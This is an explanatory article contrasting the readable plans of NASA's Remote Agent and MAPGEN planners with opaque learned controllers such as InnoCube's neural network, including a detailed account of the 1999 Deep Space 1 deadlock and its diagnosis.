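# Inspectable plans of symbolic planners versus opaque learned policies

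## What is an inspectable plan, and what makes a learned policy opaque?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program computes a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. NASA has used planning software aboard the Deep Space 1 spacecraft and on the ground to plan the daily activities of two Mars rovers. The plans are explicit data, so a person can open one, see which activity comes next and what must happen before it starts, and in many systems change the plan. More recently, engineers have begun to build controllers by training neural networks, often through trial and error in simulation. A trained network chooses each command from its latest inputs and keeps no list of future actions unless it is designed to. This is a practical problem for operators, who are responsible for a machine they often cannot reach and need to know what it is about to do.

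### One task, two controllers

Suppose a rover on Mars has to warm its panoramic camera and then photograph a rock. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, use the warming half of this job to show how activities look inside MAPGEN, the program with which NASA staff planned each day for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The heater has to be on for 25 minutes from 8:00. The activity has a start *s*, an end *e*, a state and a duration, with these values:

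*s* = 8:00, *e* = 8:25, state = on, duration = 0:25

The plan can also include the picture, which has its own start time *p* and must follow the heating, so *p* ≥ *e*. Anyone who can tell the time can work out the effect of a change. If the heater starts at 8:10 instead, it finishes at 8:35, and the picture cannot start before then.

The *goal* is an explicit statement of what the system should achieve, here a sharp picture of the rock. The system stores it separately from any way of getting there. The *plan* is the stored set of activities with their times and constraints. A *planner* is the program that searches for a plan, given the goal, a starting state (camera cold, battery charged) and a model of what actions do (25 minutes of heating warms the camera). Most planners guide the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, according to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). The *executive*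 carries out the plan. It switches the heater on at 8:00, checks that the heater came on, and later triggers the camera. A *flexible plan* sets a range of permitted times instead of an exact one, such as any heater start between 8:00 and 9:00.

The *belief state* is the system's current estimate of its hardware and surroundings, such as "heater on, camera probably warm". It can only be an estimate because sensors, like other hardware, can fail. For example, Remote Agent, the software that flew on Deep Space 1, inferred the most likely state of the hardware from sensor readings and the commands already sent (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998, *The New Millennium Remote Agent*).

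A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. A *learned policy* is one that training has fixed, usually in the *weights* of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. For the camera, the policy could be a network that receives the camera's temperature, the battery charge and the time once a second and returns one command for the heater and one for the shutter. After training on enough simulated mornings, it may heat the camera for about 25 minutes and then take a good picture every day. But the network does not store the heater activity or the rule that the picture comes after it. An operator who wants to know at 8:10 when the picture will happen cannot look it up. The best she can do is run a copy of the network with a simulated rover and watch.

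Engineers in Würzburg have flown a learned policy small enough to describe almost completely. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, to a commanded direction. Satellites use such manoeuvres to aim cameras, according to the University of Würzburg's account of the project. The first turn in orbit took place on 30 October 2025. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, passes them through three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and returns a torque command for each of the three reaction wheels, spinning discs that turn the satellite. If the layers are fully connected, the network has about 11,000 weights. The rest of the control software treats it as an "input-output black box". The policy has an explicit goal, because the target direction comes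 from outside, but it has no record of the turn ahead, such as how fast the satellite will be rotating in ten seconds or when it will brake.

A learned policy is opaque even though an engineer can print every weight and every *activation*, a number the network computes internally while it processes an input. The printout is of little use to an operator because no person chose what any of the numbers stands for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, traces the problem to training, in which people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers have some tools for examining what a network has learned. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a given piece of information from activations, and *steering* means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Barez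 and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from information found in a network. A probe might recover the camera's temperature from a network whose commands do not depend on it.

Not every policy is opaque. InnoCube's ordinary controller is also a policy, a one-line formula that counteracts the pointing error and the rotation, with two hand-tuned strengths that an engineer can reason about. In a test of seven successive turns, the formula settled within one degree of the target on three and the learned network did so on all seven, though Djebko and colleagues point out that nobody had tried to make the formula perform especially well.

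A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. It can act as an agent when developers connect its output to other software. If asked for the picture, it writes the command that turns on the heater, receives the reply, and writes the next command. Many of these models also produce a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning in words before the answer or action. For the camera, it might be: "The camera is cold, so heat it until 8:25 and then take the picture." Any operator can read that, and it looks very much like the plan above, but experimenters have to test whether the next command depends on it.

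### Legible, binding, editable

People who call a system transparent often conflate three properties of its records. A record is *legible* when a named group of people can read it and draw correct conclusions in the time they have. It is *binding* when the system acts on it, so that changing the record changes the system's behaviour. It is *editable* when operators can change it.

A representation can be legible, binding or editable without being the other two. A printed report of yesterday's heating is only legible, since the rover does not act on it and nobody can revise it once it is out. A matrix of weights in read-only memory is binding, but operators can neither read it nor alter it. InnoCube's operators can keep several network files in the satellite's storage and choose by radio command which one to load. An unloaded file is editable, in the sense that operators can replace it, but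 it controls nothing and is not legible. Loading the file, which is about 105 kB, makes it binding but no more legible.

Being able to change a controller gives operators only limited control if they can't read it. The rover's operator can change 8:25 to 8:40 in the plan and know what will follow. InnoCube's operators can swap one network for another, but they can't open the file and find the part that sets how hard to brake.

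The same satellite shows how easily a readable rule can be mistaken for one that is in force. Djebko and colleagues publish the formula that scored the network during training, and it penalises rotation faster than 10 degrees a second. Anyone with some mathematics can read it, but the satellite does not carry it, so rewriting it today would change nothing in orbit. There, a separate monitoring program enforces a limit of 20 degrees a second.

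*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) draws a related distinction between two ways of using a plan. If the plan is a program, an executive performs it step by step, and the plan directly determines what happens. If it is a communication, like directions one person gives another, whoever uses it treats it as one resource among several and keeps redeciding what to do. Remote Agent's plans are programs in this sense; Muscettola and colleagues call them "effectively programs" for the executive. MAPGEN's plans were somewhere in between, because approved plans were the basis for building low-level command sequences, and an edit to a plan reached the rover only through those sequences.

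Agre and Chapman argued against treating plans as programs, and their objections fairly describe the drawbacks of binding an executive to its plan. Unexpected things happen, and no planner can specify every detail. Someone walking to the kitchen for a pen should notice the pen on the desk just outside the door, but an executive that follows its plan exactly will walk past it. Flexible plans restore some of the lost freedom by letting the executive choose when to act.

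Some planning researchers use "legible" more narrowly, to describe how well an observer can identify the goal behind a plan, as in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026). Here we use the word for any record and any conclusion that operators need to draw from it.

### A readable plan can come from an unreadable search

The contrast between a transparent planner and an opaque network is too simple, because a plan can be readable without showing why the planner chose it. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, separate understanding a plan from explaining the planner's choice. In their example from electricity supply, a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network will be too loaded to reconfigure during the evening peak. Every line of that plan is readable, but the early step looks pointless to someone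 who has not traced its link to the peak.

Fox and colleagues think planners have an advantage over neural networks because most planners make each choice by a specific, repeatable mechanism that at least their programmers understand. But operators, such as mission scientists, are not the programmers, and "This step had the lowest heuristic distance to the goal" does not explain the choice to them. Explaining why no plan exists is even harder because the planner's evidence is an exhaustive search, which Fox and colleagues call extremely challenging to turn into a short argument.

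MAPGEN had a command that planned everything at once, and its plans were close to optimal in the number of science observations they included. Bresina and colleagues report that users rarely used it because the results lacked an intuitive structure and the staff member responsible had to defend the plan in front of scientists and engineers. When the planner could not fit an activity in, it could list the constraints that clashed, but the list could run to hundreds of items, and only the developers used it, to debug the software. The plans were made of simple statements like the one about the heater, but they were too large to inspect easily. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a human could easily spot a problem in a short plan, while a larger search space can overwhelm anyone. The article adds that a formally correct plan may still be disastrous if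 the model behind it rests on a false assumption. For example, if dust has weakened the heater, the plan's figure of 25 minutes is wrong.

Researchers who study explanation treat the difficulty of understanding a plan as a gap in computing power between user and planner. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) lists the questions users raise, such as why an action is in the plan and why the planner did not return a different plan. Unlike a network's weights, however, a finished plan can be checked without following the search, because a person or a simple program can test each step against the rules.

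### What operators need to be able to do

*Operator authority* is the operators' practical power to foresee, redirect, correct and stop a system. In the camera example, operators can foresee what the rover will do if they know at 7:30 when it will take the picture. They redirect it by asking for the crater instead of the rock. They correct it by repairing a mistake inside the system, such as the camera being wrongly recorded as warm, and they stop it by cutting the heater and leaving the rover safe. These four abilities are the test for every system described below, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

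InnoCube, for example, is easy to redirect and to stop. Operators redirect it by commanding a new direction. If the rotation or the wheel speed passes a set limit, a monitoring program, which Djebko and colleagues call a Safety Cage, shuts the network off and waits for the operators.

It is harder to foresee what the network will do. One turn took 38 seconds in simulation but 92 in orbit, and between 44 and 96 when repeated. The simulation left out some odd behaviour of the wheels, so a readable plan built on the same model might well have missed by as much, and opacity was probably not the main reason for the error. The network compares worst with a plan when it needs correcting. After the team tightened the limits on rotation, they found that the existing network might exceed them on large turns, because its training had penalised rotation but set no limit on its speed. They rewrote the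 scoring formula, trained for a further billion simulated steps and uploaded a new file, whereas the equivalent change to a plan is often to one number.

One of two competing explanations for why operators had authority over the older systems is legibility. People could see the systems' goals, plans and beliefs, so they noticed trouble in advance and knew what to change. Muscettola and colleagues support this explanation well, arguing that Remote Agent's models let spacecraft engineers with no training in AI inspect the knowledge inside the flight software, such as the rule that the spacecraft must hold a steady direction while the camera takes an image. They argue that traditional software offered nothing comparable.

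The rival claim is that authority rested on verification and restricted scope. Verification is evidence from testing, review or mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements. Restricted scope means limits on the commands, time, resources and situations in which the system may act. Muscettola and colleagues also provide support for this claim. Spacecraft engineers asked them most insistently how anyone could be sure that the software would work as advertised and avoid unintended behaviour, and a readable plan alone is not enough evidence of that. InnoCube's operators could use an unreadable controller because they limited it to 15 minutes at a time and set fixed limits on speed and torque.

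The claims overlap, since reading a model is one way of verifying it. They differ on what operators would lose if the plan became unreadable but the tests, limits and off switch stayed the same. Operators would lose most of their authority if it depended on being able to read the plan, but mainly convenience if it depended on those other safeguards.

InnoCube does not settle the question, because switching its controller off is always safe: its solar panels keep it powered even while it tumbles. Muscettola and colleagues had in mind missions like Cassini, which had only one chance to brake into orbit around Saturn and had to do it while out of contact with Earth. During that burn, the probe had no safe idle state to fall back on.

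## What could operators read and change in Remote Agent?

NASA engineers first built Remote Agent for a problem like Cassini's one-shot burn at Saturn. In October 1995 a prototype completed a simulation of that burn, writing its own plan and replanning after failures. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues report in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that people gave the prototype its goals and had no further part in the scenario. When NASA chose the software for Deep Space 1, operators wanted to be able to change its goals, send it low-level commands, correct its view of the situation and force it into a stable state. The designers therefore added most of the operators' controls after showing that the software could work without them.

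Pell and colleagues describe the full design as it stood before the October 1998 launch. Only a subset flew, for a few days in May 1999, and it controlled only part of the spacecraft, including the ion engine and the camera.

### From a goal to a command

The mission manager stores the goals in a database called the *mission profile*, which can cover the whole mission. Each goal has time constraints, which can set its start at a fixed moment, such as 10:00 on 23 October, or relative to another event, such as a week after it, with some slack. Markers called waypoints divide the profile into planning periods, which might last a few hours during an asteroid encounter and several days while the spacecraft is cruising. A waypoint can also set a budget for the period, such as no more than 10 kg of fuel.

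Shortly before one period ends, the executive requests the next plan from the mission manager and sends it the spacecraft's expected state. The mission manager selects the goals for the new period and passes them to the planner along with that state. The planner also gets information from other programs on board, such as the navigation software, which lists the asteroids to photograph, and the attitude control software, which turns the spacecraft and holds it steady, and which supplies how long each turn will take. The executive breaks the finished plan down into commands. Livingstone, the diagnosis module, updates the belief state and reports it to the executive.

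According to *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the mission profile for the 1999 flight contained only two goals, which were to spend an hour every day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner derived the rest of the plan. For example, working out the orbit requires pictures of asteroids, and the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the plan needs a turn if the spacecraft is facing elsewhere.

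### Reading a plan

A plan consists of parallel *timelines*, one for each aspect of the spacecraft that can vary separately, such as its attitude (the direction it faces) or the state of its engine. Each timeline is a sequence of *tokens*. A token describes an activity or state and gives the ranges of times within which it may start and end.

Tokens stand for conditions as well as actions. Muscettola and colleagues explain this choice with the example of attitude. A spacecraft's small thrusters may fire more often to hold a direction precisely than to make a turn, so the plan treats both in the same way, even though holding steady looks like a state and turning looks like an action. The plan therefore shows a reader the periods when the spacecraft must hold still as well as the moments when something happens.

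Pell and colleagues publish a fragment of a plan for changing the spacecraft's speed. The goals timeline holds a token called Delta_V, engineers' shorthand for a change in velocity. A Thrust token on the engine timeline satisfies it. The engine has to push in the right direction, here called *b*, so the Thrust token requires the attitude timeline to hold Point(*b*) for the whole burn. The spacecraft was previously facing direction *a*, so the attitude timeline reads Point(*a*), Turn(*a*, *b*), Point(*b*). The constraints are:

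end of Turn(*a*, *b*) = start of Point(*b*)

start of Point(*b*) ≤ start of Thrust

end of Thrust ≤ end of Point(*b*)

Suppose, with invented times, that the turn takes 20 minutes and may start at any time from 9:00 to 9:30, and that the burn lasts four hours. Point(*b*) then begins between 9:20 and 9:50. If the executive starts the turn at 9:10, the burn can begin at 9:30 at the earliest, and the spacecraft must face *b* until at least 13:30. An operator who wants to take a picture in another direction at noon can see that the burn prevents it.

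The power timeline checks that all these activities together never need more electricity than the spacecraft has. In the model that flew in 1999, thrusting needed 2,416 watts. The operations team predicted how much power the solar panels would supply and entered the figure in the mission profile. Operators could read this figure, and it constrained the planner. If it had been below 2,416 watts, the planner could not have scheduled the thrusting.

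Ground staff had a display that drew the timelines, the tokens and the constraints between them. An operator who wondered why the spacecraft was turning could trace the turn to Point(*b*), then to the burn, and then to the goal. The constraints would not show why the planner had put the burn at 9:30 rather than in the afternoon, when both were possible. Real plans were also much larger than this fragment. Muscettola and colleagues mention plans of up to 156 tokens with 186 time constraints.

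### Changing a goal

Operators most often needed to edit goals because of the schedule of the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. The schedule is known only a few weeks ahead and can change within a week, so the goals loaded at launch could not include every communication session.

To add a session, an operator fills in a Communicate goal with its earliest and latest start and end times and the radio settings. The operator saves the goal to a file in the planner's language and submits the file to a copy of the mission manager on the ground, which checks that the new goal is consistent with the rest of the profile. During the next scheduled contact, the ground team sends the file to the spacecraft, followed by a short message, MM_GOAL_UPDATE, to make the onboard mission manager process it.

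A new goal does not affect the current plan at first, because the mission manager won't read it until the executive asks for another plan. If the goal belongs in the current period, operators also have to send a command that makes the executive abandon its plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby mode and request a new plan. They need the same command if the update arrives just after the mission manager has sent the planner its goals for the next period, because the new plan would otherwise leave the goal out. Pell and colleagues made ground staff responsible for catching such cases.

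An urgent edit would therefore leave the spacecraft in standby while the planner produced a new plan, which took 50 to 90 minutes on Deep Space 1. Muscettola and colleagues point out that entering standby during a comet flyby would lose all the science, because the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready.

Passing the check on the ground did not guarantee that the planner could achieve a goal, because ground control did not know the full state of the spacecraft. Goals therefore had priorities, and if the planner could not fit them all in, it dropped or postponed the less important ones until it found a plan that worked. The software then prompted ground control to decide what to do about the goals left out. Operators could therefore read and change every goal in the profile without knowing which ones the next plan would include.

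The mission profile was also harder to write than its two brief goals suggest. Pell and colleagues intended mission designers to need to learn only the goal timelines to command the spacecraft. But Bernard and colleagues admit that constructing the profile for the 1999 flight was a "black art" that only one or two members of the Remote Agent team could perform. They recommended graphical timelines and automatic consistency checks so that future mission staff could write the goals themselves. By the definition of legible used here, the profile was legible to the people who wrote it, but the people responsible for the mission could not have edited it without help.

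Even Remote Agent's developers could not easily predict the effects of an edit. In March 1999 Deep Space 1's managers limited the experiment to about 12 hours of thrusting, down from about four days, to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid in July. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one and adjusted the profile to match. The instruction was simple, but it removed the spare time between activities. The planner had to undo earlier choices and try others, and in some situations it could not find a plan within its time limit.

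The managers also asked the team not to let the software switch the camera off, because they worried about the effect on its temperature. The team already planned to test the software by feeding it false sensor readings that made the camera's switch seem stuck on. In the new scenario the false readings lasted throughout, so Remote Agent never turned the camera off. This was an odd way to control the system, since it relied on giving it false information. Bernard and colleagues note that even small changes to the models required laborious analysis and testing, and that they sometimes made a rule for operators instead of changing a model.

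### How much to leave to the spacecraft

Operators could also decide how much of the planning to do themselves. A mission profile had the same format as a plan and was in effect a plan with most of the tokens missing, so the planner did not need a separate setting for each level of operator involvement. If operators entered only goals, the planner worked out everything else. They could also enter a token directly on the attitude or engine timeline, and the planner would treat it as another goal, check it against its model and add any supporting activities it needed.

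| What operators send | What the onboard planner does | What the executive does | Where the planner's model is applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | Builds the whole plan | Chooses exact times and methods | On board |
| Goals and some tokens | Fills in the rest of the plan | Chooses exact times and methods | On board |
| A complete plan | Nothing | Chooses exact times and methods | On the ground, if operators use their copy of the planner |
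| A file of time-tagged commands | Nothing | Issues each command at its set time | Nowhere |
| A file of commands to run at once | Nothing, though a current plan keeps running | Issues the commands immediately | Nowhere |

Operators can write a complete plan on the ground and check it before it runs, but they have to start it from standby to be sure the spacecraft is in the state the plan assumes. They can also send several plans to run one after another. If the spacecraft is not in the expected state when one of them ends, the software goes into standby and signals for help.

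Operators run traditional missions with time-tagged commands. Pell and colleagues expected ground staff to begin with these commands, move gradually towards goals as they gained confidence, and return to the commands if the software's higher functions failed. For the 1999 flight, the Remote Agent team planned a shorter version of this progression, beginning with a 12-hour run of a plan written on the ground to win the confidence of Deep Space 1's managers. An unrelated fault on the spacecraft then took up much of the available time. The managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day scenario with onboard planning. Bernard and colleagues take this as evidence of how much confidence ground tests had already built.

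Some jobs did not fit any kind of token in the planner's model. Pell and colleagues give the example of a solar panel that has unfolded only partway, which a team wants to shake loose by turning the spacecraft faster than the software normally allows. For such cases they provided a token called Exec-Activity, which contains only the name of a file. When the token starts, the executive runs the commands in that file. Operators can give the token a fixed start time or tie it to another event, such as 30 seconds after the next navigation pictures.

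The planner places an Exec-Activity token on a timeline like any other, but has no information about the commands in the file. It could therefore schedule the fast turn while the camera is taking a picture that requires the spacecraft to hold still. Operators, who wrote the file and can read it, have to prevent such clashes themselves because the program that checks the plan can't read it.

Exec-Activity also lacks the planner's ability to recover from a failed plan. If a plan fails before a goal is achieved, the planner schedules the goal again in the next plan, but an Exec-Activity token disappears once its latest start time has passed. Pell and colleagues advised operators to use the token sparingly for anything beyond simple changes of settings, and to keep a list of commands that were safe to send at any time.

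### What a flexible plan leaves open

A plan on Deep Space 1 took up about 100 kB. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, gives a rate of about 4 kilobits per second for the spacecraft's transmissions to Earth during the experiment. At that rate, sending a plan would take less than four minutes if nothing else shared the link. Operators could therefore obtain the plan, but Pell and colleagues warned that it would not let them predict the spacecraft's precise state at a given moment. They called this a "fundamental cultural change" from traditional missions, in which ground staff know when each command will run.

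Part of the uncertainty is about time. In the example above, at 9:25 the spacecraft may still be facing *a*, may be turning, or may already be facing *b*, and the plan permits all three. The turn has to finish by 9:50, so by 10:00 the spacecraft is facing *b* or the plan has failed. If a token runs past its latest permitted end, the executive abandons the plan and puts the spacecraft into standby. Muscettola and colleagues describe a plan as a "behavior envelope", a set of permitted behaviours from which the executive selects one during execution.

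The executive also settles details that are not in the plan. Its procedure for starting the ion engine covers both an engine in standby and one that is already running. If a valve is stuck on the main fuel line, the executive can try the backup line. Some tokens in the plan may never run. Since nobody knows exactly how long the engine takes to start producing thrust, the planner includes more periods of thrusting than the spacecraft may need, and the executive skips the remaining ones once the spacecraft has gained enough speed.

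This uncertainty differs from the opacity of a neural network because the executive's instructions are explicit, and an engineer can read what it will do in each case. Operators don't know which conditions it will meet, such as a slow engine or a stuck valve. They can still work out limits, for example that the burn will not start before 9:20, which no one can read off InnoCube's weights. Bernard and colleagues compared the software to the automatic fault protection on ordinary spacecraft, whose behaviour engineers can also predict only within certain bounds. The comparison is only partly apt, because fault protection takes over only when something has gone wrong, while Remote Agent made these choices all the time.

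Not knowing the exact state made it harder to send commands safely. If operators changed a setting so that the spacecraft turned more slowly, and the change arrived during a plan with a tight schedule, a turn might run past its latest end and the plan would fail. Operators could avoid this by forcing the spacecraft into standby first, but that would interrupt its work. They could tie the command to a particular event, but a fault might prevent the event. Pell and colleagues thought it less risky to send information for the software to use when it next needed it, or to change only details that did not affect its plans, though both left operators with less control. For important settings, they recommended making the change a goal, so that the planner would set aside time for it.

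For the 1999 flight, the team produced a file of predicted events so that the right specialists would be on duty for each one. They also ran a copy of the planner on the ground. On 17 May the onboard planner had to undo its choices far more often than the ground system had in a test the day before, under conditions the team believed were almost identical. The two turned out to have different lists of asteroids to photograph. The onboard planner still found a correct plan, but the ground copy could predict its behaviour only when both had the same data.

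Once a plan was running, operators could follow it in a program called ExecView, which showed the tokens on their timelines, coloured by whether each was waiting, under way, complete or overdue. When an activity started or finished at an unexpected time, ExecView recalculated the times of everything after it, which narrowed the uncertainty as the plan progressed. This relied on reports from the spacecraft reaching the ground. The team had written ExecView as a debugging tool and had not prepared it for missing data, so when some reports failed to arrive during the flight, it showed the wrong progress.

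## Did the readable plan help to diagnose the 1999 deadlock on Deep Space 1?

The plan helped the Remote Agent team notice, on the second day of the flight, that something had gone wrong, but they found the cause in the source code. The bug was a *deadlock*, a state in which two parts of a program each wait for the other and neither can continue. It was in the executive, so someone could have read the whole plan without finding a mistake.

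### Monday morning to Tuesday afternoon

At 11:04 Pacific Daylight Time on Monday 17 May 1999, a data packet from the spacecraft confirmed that the two-day scenario had begun. The onboard planner started its first plan. Its search soon worried the team, who did not yet know that the planner and its copy on the ground had different lists of asteroids.

They saw the unusual search on a display called PS Graph, which plots how deep the planner has searched against the number of possibilities it has examined. A search that never backtracks produces a straight diagonal line. On Monday the line bent away from the diagonal, and if that had continued, the planner would probably have run out of time.

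The plan could not have warned the team, because the planner had not finished producing it. The team instead relied on a simple picture of the search and a second copy of the planner to compare it with. Bernard and colleagues reasonably present the planner's success as evidence that it could cope with last-minute changes to its goals, but those changes also mean that the final ground test posed a slightly different problem from the one in flight. They admit that their discomfort was much like the objections of people who distrust autonomous spacecraft.

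The scenario then went as intended for most of a day. Remote Agent wrote a new plan in response to the simulated camera fault, turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids, and started the ion engine. At around 7:00 on Tuesday, 20 hours into the scenario, the team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the engine.

The ground team could rule out several explanations immediately. Remote Agent sent a message to the ground for every significant event, such as the start of a step in the plan, along with regular signals that its components were still running. The signals kept coming, so the software had not crashed. The messages also let the team rule out that the plan had been abandoned or that a single command had been lost. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the executive had stopped carrying out the plan in some way they had not anticipated. The next day's official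 statement, preserved in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), also described one component as suspended while others kept running.

The spacecraft seemed to be in no danger, so the team had time to investigate. Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, described the investigation to Bell in the podcast episode *LISP in Space*. The team used the executive's channel for low-level commands, first requesting a list of the running processes and what each waiting process was waiting for. Several layers of managers had to approve each batch of commands. Garret remembers each exchange taking about an hour, although light would cover the distance he gives, 150 million miles, in both directions in about 27 minutes. When the answer arrived, he says, the fault was "almost immediately obvious", because one process was waiting for something that should already have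 happened.

The team then stopped the experiment, having met about 70% of its objectives. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre that managed Deep Space 1, gives the length of the run as 29 hours, so it ended at about 16:00. By late afternoon the team had identified the cause.

Two accounts of that day give the software or its operators more credit than the technical papers do. Garret recalls that the team freed the stuck process by sending it an artificial event and that the scenario then continued, but he says his memory of the details is fuzzy. Nayak and colleagues, who wrote within weeks of the flight, report that the team stopped the run and designed a new one. In the press release, Nicola Muscettola, who worked on the planner, credits Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible reasons for the bug.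 The technical papers do not mention such a list. Livingstone, the diagnosis module, is an unlikely source because its model covered hardware such as switches, sensors and thrusters, but not the executive's own code. Muscettola may have meant the list of waiting processes.

### An event between a test and a wait

The executive did many things at once by running several *threads*, sequences of instructions among which the computer switches. The threads coordinated through events. A thread could wait for an event, or signal one and so wake any thread that was waiting for it. Each event also had a counter, which went up by one at every signal. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, published the faulty code with its names changed. One thread, here called A, repeats these steps:

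1. Compare the counter for event 1 with the count A stored last time. If they are equal, wait for event 1.
2. Store the new value of the counter.
3. Signal event 2.

Thread A compares the counter for event 1 with the number of those events it has handled, so that it doesn't miss any that arrive while it is busy. If the counter is higher, A skips the wait. Thread B produces event 1 but needs event 2 from A to continue. For example, suppose event 1 has happened five times and A has handled all five.

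| Order | What happens | Counter for event 1 | A's stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A compares the numbers and finds them equal, so its next instruction is to wait | 5 | 5 |
| Second | The computer switches to B, which signals event 1, but no thread is waiting for it yet | 6 | 5 |
| Third | B finds no new event 2 and starts to wait for one | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth | The computer switches back to A, which starts to wait for event 1 | 6 | 5 |

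A would detect the new event if it repeated the comparison, but it has already passed that instruction. A cannot signal event 2 until it wakes, and B cannot signal event 1 until it wakes, so both wait forever. On Deep Space 1, the executive never reached the command to stop the engine.

The usual fix is a *critical section*, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another thread. If the comparison and the start of the wait are both inside a critical section, event 1 can't arrive between them. It arrives either before the comparison, and A skips the wait, or after A has begun to wait, and the signal wakes A. The executive's code had no critical section around these two steps.

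Garret had designed his language to make such errors impossible, and he says the team had a formal proof that it did. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. One programmer could not get the behaviour he needed that way and called a lower-level Lisp function instead. Garret blames himself for not explaining the rule. The published code fits his account, since it reads the counter with a double colon, which Lisp programmers use to access a package's internal names.

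### A patch and a new scenario

The team quickly wrote a patch. They also designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. It included ion thrusting, three simulated failures and one plan directly after another. They built and tested the scenario and the patch together overnight, in about ten hours, and took both to the Deep Space 1 project's meeting on Wednesday.

The project accepted the scenario but declined to send the patch, because the team had not tested the patch enough. The team and the project had treated late changes the same way before the flight, often preferring a known bug that they could avoid to a fix with unknown side effects. The scenario was as new as the patch, but it mostly gave new goals to software that had already been through months of tests, whereas the patch changed the software itself.

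Managers also thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, because it had not appeared in ground tests. This argument was weaker, since the deadlock had occurred on Tuesday despite those tests. Havelund and colleagues also point out that thread switching is highly sensitive to conditions such as the operating system and the other programs running. The team therefore prepared a procedure for achieving most of the objectives even if the deadlock came back.

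The deadlock did not recur when the spacecraft ran the scenario on Friday 21 May, although the faulty code was still on board. The team completed its objectives despite a separate mismatch between the engine state recorded in the software and the engine's real condition. Marc Rayman, the deputy mission manager, was still waiting for a risk analysis that week when he wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that a new experiment would take advantage of how easy it was to generate new goals. Pandu Nayak estimated in JPL's press release that the ground team would have needed days to write a new plan without the onboard planner. The explicit goals did little to explain the deadlock, but they made it much easier to continue afterwards.

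### Thousands of runs, and two attempts at proof

Muscettola reported about 3,000 ground runs with no deadlocks, and Havelund and colleagues count more than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight system testbed. That many runs can easily miss a rare failure. If the chance of a deadlock had been one in a thousand on each run, 3,000 independent runs would have missed it about 5% of the time. At one in ten thousand, they would have missed it about three times out of four. Even these figures assume that the ground computers switched between threads as the spacecraft did. The testers had no control over the switching, so they could not force the sequence that caused the deadlock.

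A *model checker* avoids this problem. It takes a simplified description of a program and examines every state the program can reach, whatever order its threads run in. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, Havelund and colleagues used a model checker called SPIN on part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more. Each check took at most 20 seconds of computing. They found five errors with SPIN, and the developers acknowledged that tests would probably have missed them.

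One of these had the same form as the bug that later stopped the plan. Tasks in the executive could reserve a condition, such as the camera being on, and a background program compared these reservations with a record of the spacecraft's state. If the two agreed and no new event had arrived, the program paused until the next event. SPIN found a sequence in which a condition failed after the check for new events but before the pause, so the program paused and missed the failure. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section around the check and the pause.

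The researchers did not find the bug that caused the 1999 deadlock because developers added the faulty code, in another part of the executive, after the study had ended. The researchers were also evaluating the method, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify all of Remote Agent. The developers had a written account of this kind of error and how to fix it, but it still reappeared in new code.

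After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the same research group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the fault, without saying where it was. The group aimed to finish over the weekend, before the Remote Agent team returned from mission control. On Friday afternoon some members began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday they gave these to colleagues and explained the structure of the code, but not where they suspected the bug was. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. A tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

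Havelund and colleagues call this a "clean room" experiment, but the group already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both halves of the group also recognised the pattern from 1997, which they say helped greatly to narrow the search. The model checker confirmed a suspicion that people had formed by reading. The result is still striking, because the group confirmed in two days an error that thousands of runs had not produced. The plan played no part in the exercise.

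### What each kind of record contributed

The plan led the team to expect the engine to stop, so it helped somewhat in detecting the fault. A traditional list of time-tagged commands would have helped at least as much, because it gives exact times. The managers' limit of about 12 hours of thrusting would eventually have revealed the fault too. Operators needed some record of what should happen next, and a symbolic planner was only one way to produce it.

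The event messages narrowed the search, partly because the executive worked through named steps, so engineers could tell a halted plan from one it had abandoned. The low-level commands then showed which process was stuck. Garret, in *Lisping at JPL* (2002), calls the ability to type expressions into Lisp running on the spacecraft "invaluable" for finding the problem. Engineers could learn how the process had become stuck only from the source code.

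During the deadlock the plan was still readable, but the executive had stopped acting on it. If an operator had edited the plan to end the burn an hour earlier, the spacecraft would not have responded. A new goal would also have had no effect until the executive requested another plan. The low-level commands and a single command from the ground that disabled Remote Agent altogether still worked, because neither depended on the plan. The project had insisted on having the disabling command from the start of the flight as a safety net.

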